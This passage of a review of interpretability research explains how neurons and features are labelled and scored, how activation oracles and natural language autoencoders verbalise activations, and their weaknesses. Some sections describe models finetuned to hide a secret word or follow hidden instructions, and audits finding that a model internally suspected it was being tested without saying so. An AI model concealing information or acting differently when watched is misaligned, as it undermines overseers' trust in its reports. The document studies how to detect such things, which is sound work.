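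These examples are the best evidence here that a concept can be clearer in a combination of neurons than in any single one. But Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents the phrases and colours this way. A transcoder could find a convenient combination that no later part of the network uses.

For some practical uses, it is enough that some neurons are readable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap select neurons as ready-made detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally detected it better than searches for keywords or similar passages, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose models completely. In *Interpretability team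 priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) explains that the team now favours research likely to help safety work within about 18 months.

### Evidence that would decide between the views

The most direct check on the 90% estimate would be a labelling study, and inneratom-ai has announced one. Raters should decide before they see any neurons how weak a firing still counts and when two uses are related, because the result will depend on these choices. The study should draw neurons at random and use several corpora, including unusual inputs. It also needs a null baseline, which random directions could provide. Tigges and colleagues compared neurons with random directions when they analysed modes, and raters could do the same without knowing which was which. If 90% of neurons and 80% of random directions seemed to have one job, the 90% would mostly reflect the raters' ability to find patterns.

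Labeling a neuron does not show that the firings outside its label are unimportant. Researchers could test this by ablating every neuron in a layer at once, but only where its label does not apply. If the model's predictions hardly changed, the labels would cover nearly everything the model uses those neurons for. If the predictions became much worse, the labels would be missing other uses. For comparison, researchers could ablate equally strong firings that the labels do cover.

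Superposition calls for a different experiment because it predicts that some later component reads a concept from a combination of otherwise unrelated neurons. Researchers would have to find such a component, change the combination, and check that the output changes as though the concept had appeared or disappeared. Changing the neurons one at a time should not have the same effect. Cammarata knows of no such published circuit except the original car example, which Cammarata helped to discover and now considers a mistake. A few well-tested cases in language models would show that reading neurons separately misses part of the computation. If researchers searched thoroughly and kept finding none, Cammarata's hypothesis would be much more convincing.

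## Language models that write explanations of neurons and features

People cannot label every neuron in a modern model by hand, and a sparse autoencoder can have millions of features. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4, its best model at the time, to write a short description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL and to grade the descriptions. Most later systems also pair a model that writes descriptions with a model that grades them.

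### Explain, simulate, score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used three steps:

1. An explainer model receives passages in which the neuron fired strongly, with the activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. It writes a short description, such as "days of the week".
2. A simulator model receives a set of passages and the description, but no activations. For each token, it predicts how strongly a neuron that fits the description would fire.
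3. The score is the correlation between the simulated and the real activations, over all tokens in all the passages.

If a is the real activation at a token, s the simulated one, and ā and s̄ their averages, then

score = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(s − s̄)²]

Suppose the real activations at five tokens are (0, 0, 8, 0, 2) and the simulated ones are (0, 0, 10, 0, 0). Both lists average 2. Subtracting 2 leaves (−2, −2, 6, −2, 0) and (−2, −2, 8, −2, −2). The products of the pairs add up to 60, and the squares add up to 48 and 80, so the score is 60/√(48 × 80), or about 0.97.

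The score of 0.97 is close to perfect, even though the description misses the firing at the fifth token, because large activations dominate a correlation. If a neuron fires at 8 on days of the week and at 2 on something unrelated, a description that mentions only the days gets a nearly perfect score. The score also ignores scale, so simulated activations of (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) would get 0.97 too.

Even by this lenient measure, most of the 2023 descriptions did badly, with an average score of 0.151. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4's descriptions were also worse than ones written by people. Scores improved when GPT-4 came up with possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing how the neuron responded to them. Scores fell sharply when the neurons came from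 larger models, according to *Automated Interpretability*, a Bau Lab course page.

A low score has several possible causes. The neuron may respond to many unrelated things, or to something people have no word for. The explainer may have missed a simple pattern, or the simulator may have applied a good description badly. The 2023 results are therefore weak evidence that GPT-2's neurons have no clear meaning, though they show that GPT-4 could not find and use such a meaning for most of them.

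### Testing the best descriptions of 2023

Researchers can check a description like "days of the week" without a simulator by testing whether the neuron fires on every day of the week and on nothing else. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 descriptions this way in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They chose the 300 at random from the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8, of which they counted roughly 1,700.

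For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each into a sentence. The researchers checked whether the neuron fired on them. They also searched a large corpus for text that made the neuron fire, and asked GPT-3.5 whether that text fit the description.

On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the inputs that its description covered (the paper calls this precision), and only 50% of the inputs that made it fire fit the description (recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56. The "days of the week" neuron fired in a sentence about a music class on Wednesday but not in one that began with "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the real descriptions were informative.

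The test was strict in that Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as a firing. Many of the unexpected firings may have been weak, with little effect on GPT-2's output. A higher threshold could have raised the 50% but could only have lowered the number of days and years on which the neurons fired.

Among the 300 neurons, the simulation score was almost uncorrelated with the F1 score (−0.1). All 300 had similar simulation scores, which makes a strong correlation unlikely, but Huang and colleagues also give a more basic reason. OpenAI computed each score on ten passages, five in which the neuron fired most strongly and five chosen at random. For example, a neuron might fire only on "2000" but be described as firing on "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 0.5%, and the test cannot expose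 the mistake in the other 99.5% of cases.

Descriptions in ordinary language can also be too vague to test. GPT-4 described one neuron as firing on "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which doesn't make clear whether a question mark should count. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest that it might be better to write explanations in a programming language when decisions depend on them.

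In their other test, they checked whether the model uses the neurons for the concept in the description. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with "2001". If the model uses a neuron to represent the year, copying its activation from that prompt into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer "2001" instead of "2024". Since single neurons might have too little effect, they also changed whole groups of neurons with similar descriptions, on tasks such as converting miles, putting verbs into the past tense and naming capitals.

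Changing groups of neurons chosen by GPT-4's descriptions altered the answers about as often as changing random groups of the same size. Descriptions that mentioned numbers did better than chance, but far worse than simply picking the neurons whose activations best separated the relevant words from other words in the test prompts. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons ranked this way accounted for 80% of the effect of changing every neuron. So some neurons did carry these concepts, but the descriptions were a poor way to find them.

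Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer. Later work on Llama 3.1 8B did find such neurons. Arora and colleagues identified one of them, the "say a capital" neuron, but they selected it by its influence on the output and used its description only afterwards.

### Cheaper ways to score a description

Simulation needs a prediction for every token, which takes too much compute for millions of features. It can also give high scores to descriptions that are too broad. The research group EleutherAI points out that if a feature fires on "stop" only in the phrase "don't stop", a simulator that marks every "stop" can still achieve a high correlation.

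Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, therefore treat a description as a classifier that should separate text where the feature fires from text where it doesn't. Their two main methods ask a language model yes-or-no questions:

- In detection, the model reads the description and five passages, and judges in which of them the feature fires.
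- In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are between markers, and the model judges whether the marked tokens fit the description.

For a feature described as "the tight end position in American football", detection only requires the model to recognise a passage about a tight end. Fuzzing requires it to reject the same passage if the markers are around "speaks to the".

| Method | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
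|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding similarity | About $50 | 0.32 |

The costs in the table are for Llama 3.1 70B as the grader, except for embedding similarity, which uses a small model to turn the description and the passages into vectors and then measures how close they are. The human raters judged how well each description matched the marked text, which is close to fuzzing by hand. Their ratings agreed with the fuzzing scores, which shows that the model grades much as people would, but people and the model could both give a high score to a description that omits half of what the feature does.

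The scoring methods sometimes give the same description very different scores. The description "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. Fuzzing involved recognising a marked URL, which is easy, but simulation required predicting which parts of the URL would make the feature fire. Another description, of verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. It identified the right kind of word but included too little about the context. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one method.

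Scores also depend on which passages the explainer saw. For one feature, the passages that activated it most strongly led to a description about buffers that separate or protect things. Passages from the whole range of activations led to a broader description that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and detection accuracy rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.54 when the wider sample changed a clear description about food and leftovers to a vague one about prepositions and articles. Sampling widely helped on average, but a fixed rule for choosing passages will suit some features badly.

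### Scores without reading the description

A grader can do well on these tests for reasons unrelated to the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their descriptions. The software that built the tests marked an average of 3.6 tokens in passages where the feature did not fire and 1.9 in passages where it did. Chen wrote a rule that only counts the marks. When the rule was given the number of marks that non-firing passages carry, it was 96.9% accurate, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had read the descriptions.

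OpenAI's 2023 data has a similar weakness. Each file begins with the five passages where the neuron fires most strongly. Predicting 1 for every token in those five passages and 0 everywhere else gave an average correlation of 0.227 on a sample of 400 neurons. GPT-4's simulations, which used the descriptions, averaged 0.160 on the same neurons. GPT-4 did not see the order of the passages, so it could not have relied on it. But the comparison shows how much of a simulation score can come from knowing which passages make the neuron fire most strongly, without knowing which words in them make it fire.

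Chen found little sign that the graders had exploited the marks. In a version of the test where counting the marks was useless, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001. The descriptions also passed a cleaner test, in which passages were cut at random points. A commercial model called Jev simulated the activations with an average correlation of 0.331 when it had the right description, and 0.013 when it had another feature's. But a score of 84% does not prove that a description is good, because a rule that never sees the description gets 97%. Chen recommends publishing the best score of such a rule next to every result.

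### Training a model to write better descriptions

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce kept OpenAI's three steps but trained models for them. They finetuned Llama 3.1 8B to predict a neuron's activations from a description. Simulation then took little enough compute that they could try many descriptions of the same neuron and keep the best. They then finetuned GPT-4o-mini on the best descriptions to serve as the explainer.

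A single description is often far off, so it helps to try many. One neuron fired most strongly on English, Russian and Italian text about unrelated subjects. The explainer's attempts included "specific terms related to technical information", which scored 0.01, words with certain capital letters, which scored 0.28, and word fragments like "ab", "stab" and "CAB", which scored 0.86. The average best score rose with the number of attempts, but each further attempt added less.

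Transluce used 25 attempts to describe each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with separate descriptions for positive and negative activations. The project cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

On 100 random neurons, the machine-written descriptions scored an average of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's. This gap may overstate the machine's advantage, because the expert, one of the paper's authors, tried about three descriptions per neuron, while the explainer had 25 attempts. The simulator had also been trained on descriptions by a similar explainer and may have favoured their style. When the researchers replaced it with a larger model that had not been trained for the task, the machine's lead shrank, with average scores of 0.38 for the machine and 0.34 for the expert.

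Both comparisons used the same descriptions and neurons, so the fall from 0.61 to 0.38 came from the simulator alone. Simulation scores therefore cannot be compared across studies that use different simulators, and it is hard to tell what caused the improvement over OpenAI's 0.151. Choi and colleagues also worry that a trained simulator could learn links between descriptions and activations that people would not recognise, and then give higher scores to descriptions that make less sense to people.

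The scores still came mostly from each neuron's strongest activations. When Choi and colleagues used the descriptions to investigate the model's mistakes, they found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

### Describing what a unit does to the output

All these descriptions cover what activates a neuron or feature. The texts that activate it may not reveal anything about what it adds to the output, as with the neuron that promotes "John".

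*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods that show the explainer how a unit affects the model's output. The first multiplies the unit's output vector by W_U, as the logit lens does with an activation, and gives the explainer the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. The second forces the unit to a high activation on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. Neither method needs a search through a large corpus.

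One feature in the study fires on text about competition in business and finance, and makes the model more likely to output words about war. Describing only the text that activates it or only its effect on the output would be misleading. Together, they suggest that the feature helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

To compare the methods, the researchers tested each description against what activates the unit and how the unit affects the model's output. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and the description passed if the first group had the higher average activation. For the output test, they amplified the unit while the model wrote text, then did the same with two random units. Another language model then chose which of the three sets of texts matched the description, with a 33% chance of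 being right by guessing.

Descriptions based on activating text usually scored higher on the input test, and those based on the output usually scored higher on the output test, sometimes by 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all the evidence generally worked best on both. Even so, the best descriptions passed the output test only about 66% of the time for features in the residual stream, and 45% to 50% for features in MLP layers. Strongly amplifying a unit at every token may also affect the text differently than the unit does in a normal run.

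In a sample of 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests, the two kinds of description were similar for 41. For another 46, the output either added a different aspect or revealed a broader concept. For the remaining 13, the two descriptions had no clear relation.

A feature's effect on the model's output can also help researchers find text that activates it when nothing in their corpus does. Researchers call such features dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took dead features from SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, looked at which tokens they promoted or suppressed, and built prompts from those tokens. The prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream and 9% of those in MLP layers. In most successful cases, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough. A pipeline that starts from activating text in the corpus would have left these working features without a description.

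Paulo and colleagues found a slight tendency for features with low fuzzing scores to have effects that are easier to describe. One feature makes the model write words associated with reputation, although the text that activates it follows no simple pattern. When a unit scores poorly on text, it is therefore worth examining its output before giving up on it.

### Agents that run experiments

A language model that is given a fixed list of passages cannot test its explanation of a neuron or feature. If every passage contains "don't stop", the passages don't show whether "stop" alone would activate the neuron or feature. A human researcher would write a sentence with "stop" but without "don't" and check the activation. OpenAI's revision step in 2023 was a simple version of this test, and later systems let the language model choose what to test.

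MAIA, an early example described by Bau Lab, gave GPT-4V tools for creating and editing images, so that it could show an image model new pictures, see how a neuron responded and plan another experiment. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes a similar loop for studying parts of a language model's circuits. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 examines the latest results, proposes three to five hypotheses and chooses the next experiments, which can include interventions. It stops when it settles on a final hypothesis. The system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses one agent to find SAE features, another to propose, test and refine their descriptions, and a third to coordinate the two.

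Tigges and colleagues reported the most impressive results for descriptions written this way, using agents that experimented on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model distinguished passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. A model's token-by-token predictions of the neuron's strong firings recovered 73% of the restorable damage from ablating it. A model also used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

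A wrong description can score well on the first test when the comparison passages are random text. Suppose a neuron fires on "stop" only after "don't", but its description is just "the word 'stop'". The judge sees 100 passages where the neuron fires and 100 random ones, one of which contains "stop" in another phrase. It gets only that passage wrong, so its accuracy is 99.5%. If all 100 comparison passages contained "stop" without "don't", the judge would get all of them wrong, and its accuracy with the same description would fall to 50%.

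Paulo and colleagues raise the same problem with their own detection scores. Most SAE features fire in less than 0.1% of text, so random passages rarely contain even the word that matters. They suggest taking comparison passages from features with similar directions, and cite earlier findings that many descriptions do not distinguish between such features. An agent could also write the near misses. Until someone repeats the test with near misses, the 95% shows that the descriptions identify roughly the right subject, but gives little indication of how precise they are.

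Even on random text, 95% accuracy is too low for a monitor. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage in 1,000 and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of passage. In a million passages, it would correctly flag 950 of the 1,000 strong firings, but it would also flag 49,950 passages where the neuron did not fire strongly. Fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. Reading the neuron's actual activation takes very little computation and avoids these errors, so the description is useful for understanding the neuron but not as a substitute for measuring it.

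The 73% is better evidence because it measures how well the model performs using the predictions. If ablating a neuron increases the model's loss by 0.10, and the best possible simulation of this kind could undo 0.08 of that, then a simulation that undoes 0.058 scores 73%. A description that missed the firings the model depends on could still get a high correlation or pass a detection test, but it could not score this high. The 73% also comes closest to answering Huang and colleagues' second question, whether a description has anything to do with how the model uses the neuron.

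It still covers only strong firings, and the percentage is a share of the restorable damage, which is less than the total damage. It also does not show how well the model would work if simulations replaced thousands of neurons at once, since small errors in each simulation could add up.

When an agent writes text that sets a new record for a neuron's activation, it shows that its description of the neuron holds for inputs it had not seen in the corpus. But this does not test whether the description covers everything that activates the neuron. A description of the Colorado neuron that left out its rare tornado mode could still lead to a record-setting passage about Colorado. Huang and colleagues' test would catch the omission because it starts from the text that makes the neuron fire and checks whether the description covers it.

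For some purposes, a rough description is enough. Shone and Dunlap used automated descriptions, along with top passages and Jacobian lens readings, to shortlist neurons that might detect harmful text. They then measured how well the neurons' activations detected it. With this method, a wrong description can lead an investigator to waste time on a useless neuron or miss a useful one, but it does not affect the measurement of how well a neuron detects harmful text.

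## Language models trained to describe activations directly

A verbaliser is a second language model that describes an activation vector in words. Researchers insert the vector at a token position while the verbaliser runs. By contrast, the explainer models that label neurons work from passages that make a neuron fire and never receive an activation vector.

### Inserting an activation into a prompt

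The simplest version needs no training. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, use four steps:

1. They run a model on a source prompt and save h at one layer and token.
2. They write a second prompt that invites a description and contains a placeholder, such as "Tell me facts about X".
3. They run a model on the second prompt and replace the activation at X with the saved one.
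4. They let the run continue and read the text it produces.

The logit lens and the tuned lens are special cases in which the activation goes straight into the last layer.

The second prompt contains nothing else from the source text, so any information about that text must come through the inserted activation. For the last token of "Alexander the Great", descriptions of activations from successive layers referred first to Great Britain, then to the Great Depression, and finally to Alexander. On 12 tasks that required reading an attribute from an activation, the method did significantly better than trained probes on six and about as well on five.

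Patchscopes typically fail because the layers after the insertion can add information. If the activation represents only France and the prompt asks for a capital, those layers can supply "Paris" whether or not the first run had computed it. On two-step factual questions, a Patchscope was right 50% of the time, compared with 20% when the model answered directly. This helps correct errors, but it also means that the second run reached answers the original run had not.

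### Training a model to answer questions about activations

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, train a copy of the target model for the job. They put an instruction, for example to talk like a pirate, before an ordinary message and save the target model's activations on the message. GPT then writes questions and answers about the instruction. Each training example has three parts: the activations, a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and the answer. Training minimises

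loss = −Σ log p(answer token | activations, question, earlier answer tokens)

This is ordinary next-word training with activations as an extra input.

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested a verbaliser trained only on this data against models that hide a secret. The verbaliser came within the margin of error of the best earlier interpretability methods on all three tests. However, it was sensitive to the learning rate, scoring 91% on a test about the user's gender with the best rate and 65% with the second best.

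The training data may also encourage guessing. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) points out that the questions often ask for details of a complicated prompt that are hard to recover from the activations. A verbaliser that has to answer them anyway learns to be vague or to make something up.

Activation Oracles keep the question-and-answer format but add two kinds of training task. In one, the oracle answers yes/no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive. In the other, it predicts the words just before or after the point where the activations came from. This second task can use any text, so its supply of examples is unlimited. The full training set has about a million examples, and training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took ten hours on one H100 GPU.

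The oracle's prompt gives the layer number, a placeholder for each activation, and a question. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

If h is (3, 4), its length is 5, so v = (0, 20) is rescaled to (0, 5), and adding it to h gives (3, 9). This rescaling gives every activation a suitable strength, but the oracle receives only the direction of v, not its length.

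The best-known test is based on the game Taboo. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models that other researchers had finetuned to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. When asked directly about activations from these models, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On another test, where the models followed hidden instructions, the scores were closer, 59% against 52%. The oracle had trained only on activations from the models before they were finetuned.

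When an activation oracle fails, it typically gives a confident wrong answer. Its training never rewards it for expressing doubt, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that its answers are plain text with no sign of how certain it is.

### Descriptions that must allow the activation to be rebuilt

Question-and-answer training needs cases where researchers already know the answer. Natural language autoencoders avoid this by checking a description against the activation itself. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the target model together. (Slava Chalnev developed a similar method independently in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*.)

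1. The verbaliser receives one activation h and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one h came from, reads the description and outputs a vector ĥ.
3. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to a small error.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

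FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. The FVE is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing h̄, and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly.

The verbaliser writes nonsense without initial training, so both models first learn from summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a text and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of it. This training gives a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

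On five tests with known answers, descriptions also became more informative during this training, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. An audit of the same model shows the method's practical value more clearly. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the prompt gave any obvious cue, which led the team to suspect bad training data. They then found training examples with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language.

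The descriptions regularly invent details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) found that, for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about names and 24% about other details.

### Does the verbaliser read the activation or guess the text?

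Suppose researchers give a verbaliser the activations from a sentence about the United States, ask for the country's currency, and get "dollar". The target model may have computed "dollar", or the verbaliser may have recovered the words "United States" from the activations and supplied the currency from its own knowledge. In the second case, the answer would show only that the activations identify the input, which is true of almost any network, as Pimentel and colleagues showed for probes.

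*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six kinds of fact that earlier papers had used to evaluate verbalisers. Llama 3.1 8B served as both target and verbaliser.

| What the answering model receives | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One token's activation, no training (Patchscopes) | 38% |
| All tokens' activations, after LatentQA training | 64% |
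| The original text, no activations | 64% |
| Text reconstructed from the activations | 64% |

For the last row, a separate model learned from 8.8 million passages to turn activations back into text, and an ordinary copy of Llama answered using that text. The researchers scored Patchscopes leniently, inserting the activation at every layer in turn and counting a success if any output contained the answer.

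These results show that the test cannot distinguish whether the LatentQA verbaliser recovers the text or reads a fact the target model has computed. Li and colleagues therefore built PersonaQA, a test in which the target model has knowledge that the verbaliser lacks. They finetuned the target on biographies of invented people and gave the verbaliser activations from prompts about those people.

The LatentQA verbaliser named the right country 72% of the time when the facts fitted stereotypes about a person's name, but 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people. The verbaliser received activations from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, but its answers matched the stereotypes better than what that model had learned. In a third version, where the researchers also invented the answers, both methods scored zero on every question.

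They also reversed the roles, teaching the facts to the verbaliser but not to the target. The LatentQA verbaliser then gave the "right" answer in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the question, although the target could not have supplied those answers. Some may have been lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers.

The zero scores may understate what verbalisers can read, because a verbaliser that has never seen an invented word may be unable to spell it even if the activation contains it. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled version with real words, such as "pizza", as answers. The oracles had never trained on the invented people, so they could not answer from their own knowledge. On three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it. This is good evidence that oracles can read some knowledge from activations, but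 14% is too low to rely on.

The facts may also be hard for any method to find. In a related dataset, Li and colleagues' linear probes reached only 25%. The finetuned models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the people correctly, but did little better than chance on yes/no questions about the same facts.

### Same words, different state

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tested the published Qwen3 oracles on tasks where recovering nearby text should not help. In the cleanest experiment, Qwen3-32B worked on 25 problems, each in a complete version and a version with key information missing. The researchers found 54 short phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that appeared in its reasoning on both versions. They gave the oracle the activations on each phrase and asked about missing information.

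If the oracle had detected the model's state, it should have answered differently for the two versions. It gave both the same classification in 53 of 54 cases. It never identified what was missing, and it reported missing information 59% of the time when the problem was complete.

This shows that the oracle's answers were useless for the task, but it doesn't show why. The activations on such neutral phrases may not contain the difference. A probe that could distinguish the two versions would have shown that the information was there and the oracle failed to report it.

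The other tests went little better:

- Before the model had written its answer to an arithmetic problem, the oracle predicted "10" and "12" over and over, for problems whose answers ranged from −8,369 to 138.
- When a user's stated preference had changed the model's answer without any mention in its reasoning, the oracle detected this with an AUC of 0.60. A probe reached 0.77, but on the same examples it had trained on.
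- When the model was about to backtrack in its reasoning, about 10% of the oracle's explanations were correct and specific. Half of these remained after the researchers removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text.

Jakkli and colleagues also ran the oracle without activations. The target model, Qwen3, often refuses to discuss events such as the Tiananmen Square massacre or gives false answers about them. On some of these topics, the oracle revealed more without activations than with them. The oracle is a finetuned copy of Qwen3, so it has the same knowledge, and its finetuning seems to have weakened the censorship. An investigator who saw only the normal run would have wrongly concluded that the oracle got this information from the activations.

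The oracles did better at tasks closer to their training. They detected that researchers had pushed the model slightly towards talking like a pirate, even when the push was so weak that another language model detected no change in the text, so recovering the text cannot explain the oracles' success.

Bauer and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the criticism, reply that some of the poor scores come from how researchers use the oracles. Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to everything. On a test for answers biased towards the user, the original oracle was 50% accurate, but the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUC of 0.83. Villuri and colleagues found the same misplaced threshold in a model's own answers. A misplaced threshold cannot fully explain the poor scores, though, because the 0.60 that Jakkli and colleagues reported was already an AUC, which does not depend on a threshold.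 Their test had only 20 examples, so chance may account for part of the difference.

The amount of input also affects the oracle's performance. When asked why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack, the oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's own score when it answered from the full text.

Bauer and colleagues also changed the training by having a language model split a chain of reasoning in two and write questions about the second part that were hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle received activations from only the first part. Together with other changes, this raised the score on their own benchmark from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. They describe the gain in capability as marginal and the reduction in vague and invented answers as substantial.

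They recommend asking an oracle the same question several times. On Taboo, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed raised this to 94.3%, but left 19.4% of the cases. Checking for agreement filters out random guesses but not a fixed bias, so the repeated "10" and "12" might well have passed.

An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent from the activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between whether an activation contains a concept and whether an oracle can put it into words, and describes finetuned oracles that fail to report particular concepts.

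### Why a good reconstruction can come from false sentences

Natural language autoencoders require a description to contain enough information to rebuild the activation. This requirement seems to avoid these problems, but the information does not have to be in what the sentences mean. For example, a verbaliser might correctly write "about dogs" for one activation and "about cooking" for another, and the reconstructor might turn each phrase back into the right activation. If the two phrases were swapped in both models, the reconstruction would be just as good, but both descriptions would be false.

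This holds for any reversible rewriting π of the descriptions. If V is the verbaliser and R the reconstructor, then

R(π⁻¹(π(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

Suppose a verbaliser V describes an activation h in text, and a reconstructor recovers h from that text. If the verbaliser instead writes π(V(h)), where π is a reversible change to the text, and the reconstructor first undoes π, the reconstruction error stays the same. Training on this error alone therefore cannot favour true descriptions over false ones. If the descriptions are true, it is because of the summaries used at the start of training and the way language models already use words.

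*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much the results depend on the summaries used to start training. In its experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, one autoencoder started from summaries by Claude in which every statement was false. Although 99.3% of its claims about the text were false, this autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one that started from normal summaries. Even with normal summaries, the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

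Training removed some kinds of nonsense. When the researchers added a call to destroy Carthage to all of Claude's summaries, the verbaliser at first copied the sentence but dropped it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The sentence was the same for every text, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. Training doesn't push the verbaliser to drop a false claim that helps the reconstructor, as one that varies with the text can.

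A few true words may also account for most of the score. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when told to make everything up. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which covers that word, still reached 0.67. The other paragraphs could therefore contain almost anything without lowering the score much.

These experiments used a small model and a fifth of the usual training documents. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 made far more true claims despite a lower FVE of 0.61, which also shows that FVE is only loosely connected to the truth of an autoencoder's claims.

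Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the information is not hidden in the exact wording. But these changes preserve the meaning of each claim, so the test cannot detect false claims. A more relevant test is to delete single claims. Removing true claims harmed the reconstruction more on average than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to judge an individual claim. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

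All these checks compare claims about the text with the text itself, which is impossible for a claim such as "the model suspects a test". The team therefore looked at whether such claims became more or less common when they should. In 10 of 16 evaluations, descriptions mentioned a test in more than 5% of Opus 4.6's transcripts, and in seven of those 10 evaluations the model never wrote that it suspected one. Mentions tended to become rarer when the researchers made the prompts more realistic.

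A verbaliser would produce the same pattern if it recovered the prompt's text and classified it as exam-like. Another experiment avoids this problem by keeping the prompts fixed and adding a direction for "this is a test" to the activations. The verbaliser then mentioned tests more often, and it mentioned them less often when the researchers subtracted the direction. This shows that the verbaliser can detect the direction, but not how often the model represents its input as a test in normal use.

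Editing a description gives more direct evidence that the model uses the information described. In one experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than with a random change. This supports the description's claim about the reward, but not its other claims.

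### Asking a model about its own state

A model might also report on its activations without a second model or any special training, an approach that Barez and colleagues call introspective interpretability. These reports are hard to verify because models can imitate the many human accounts of inner life in their training data. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, addresses this by inserting a known concept into the activations and checking whether the model reports it.

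To get a vector v for the concept "all capitals", Lindsey subtracted the model's activations on a control text from its activations on a text in capitals. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its activations, added a multiple of v to those activations, and asked whether it noticed anything. In control trials, Lindsey added nothing.

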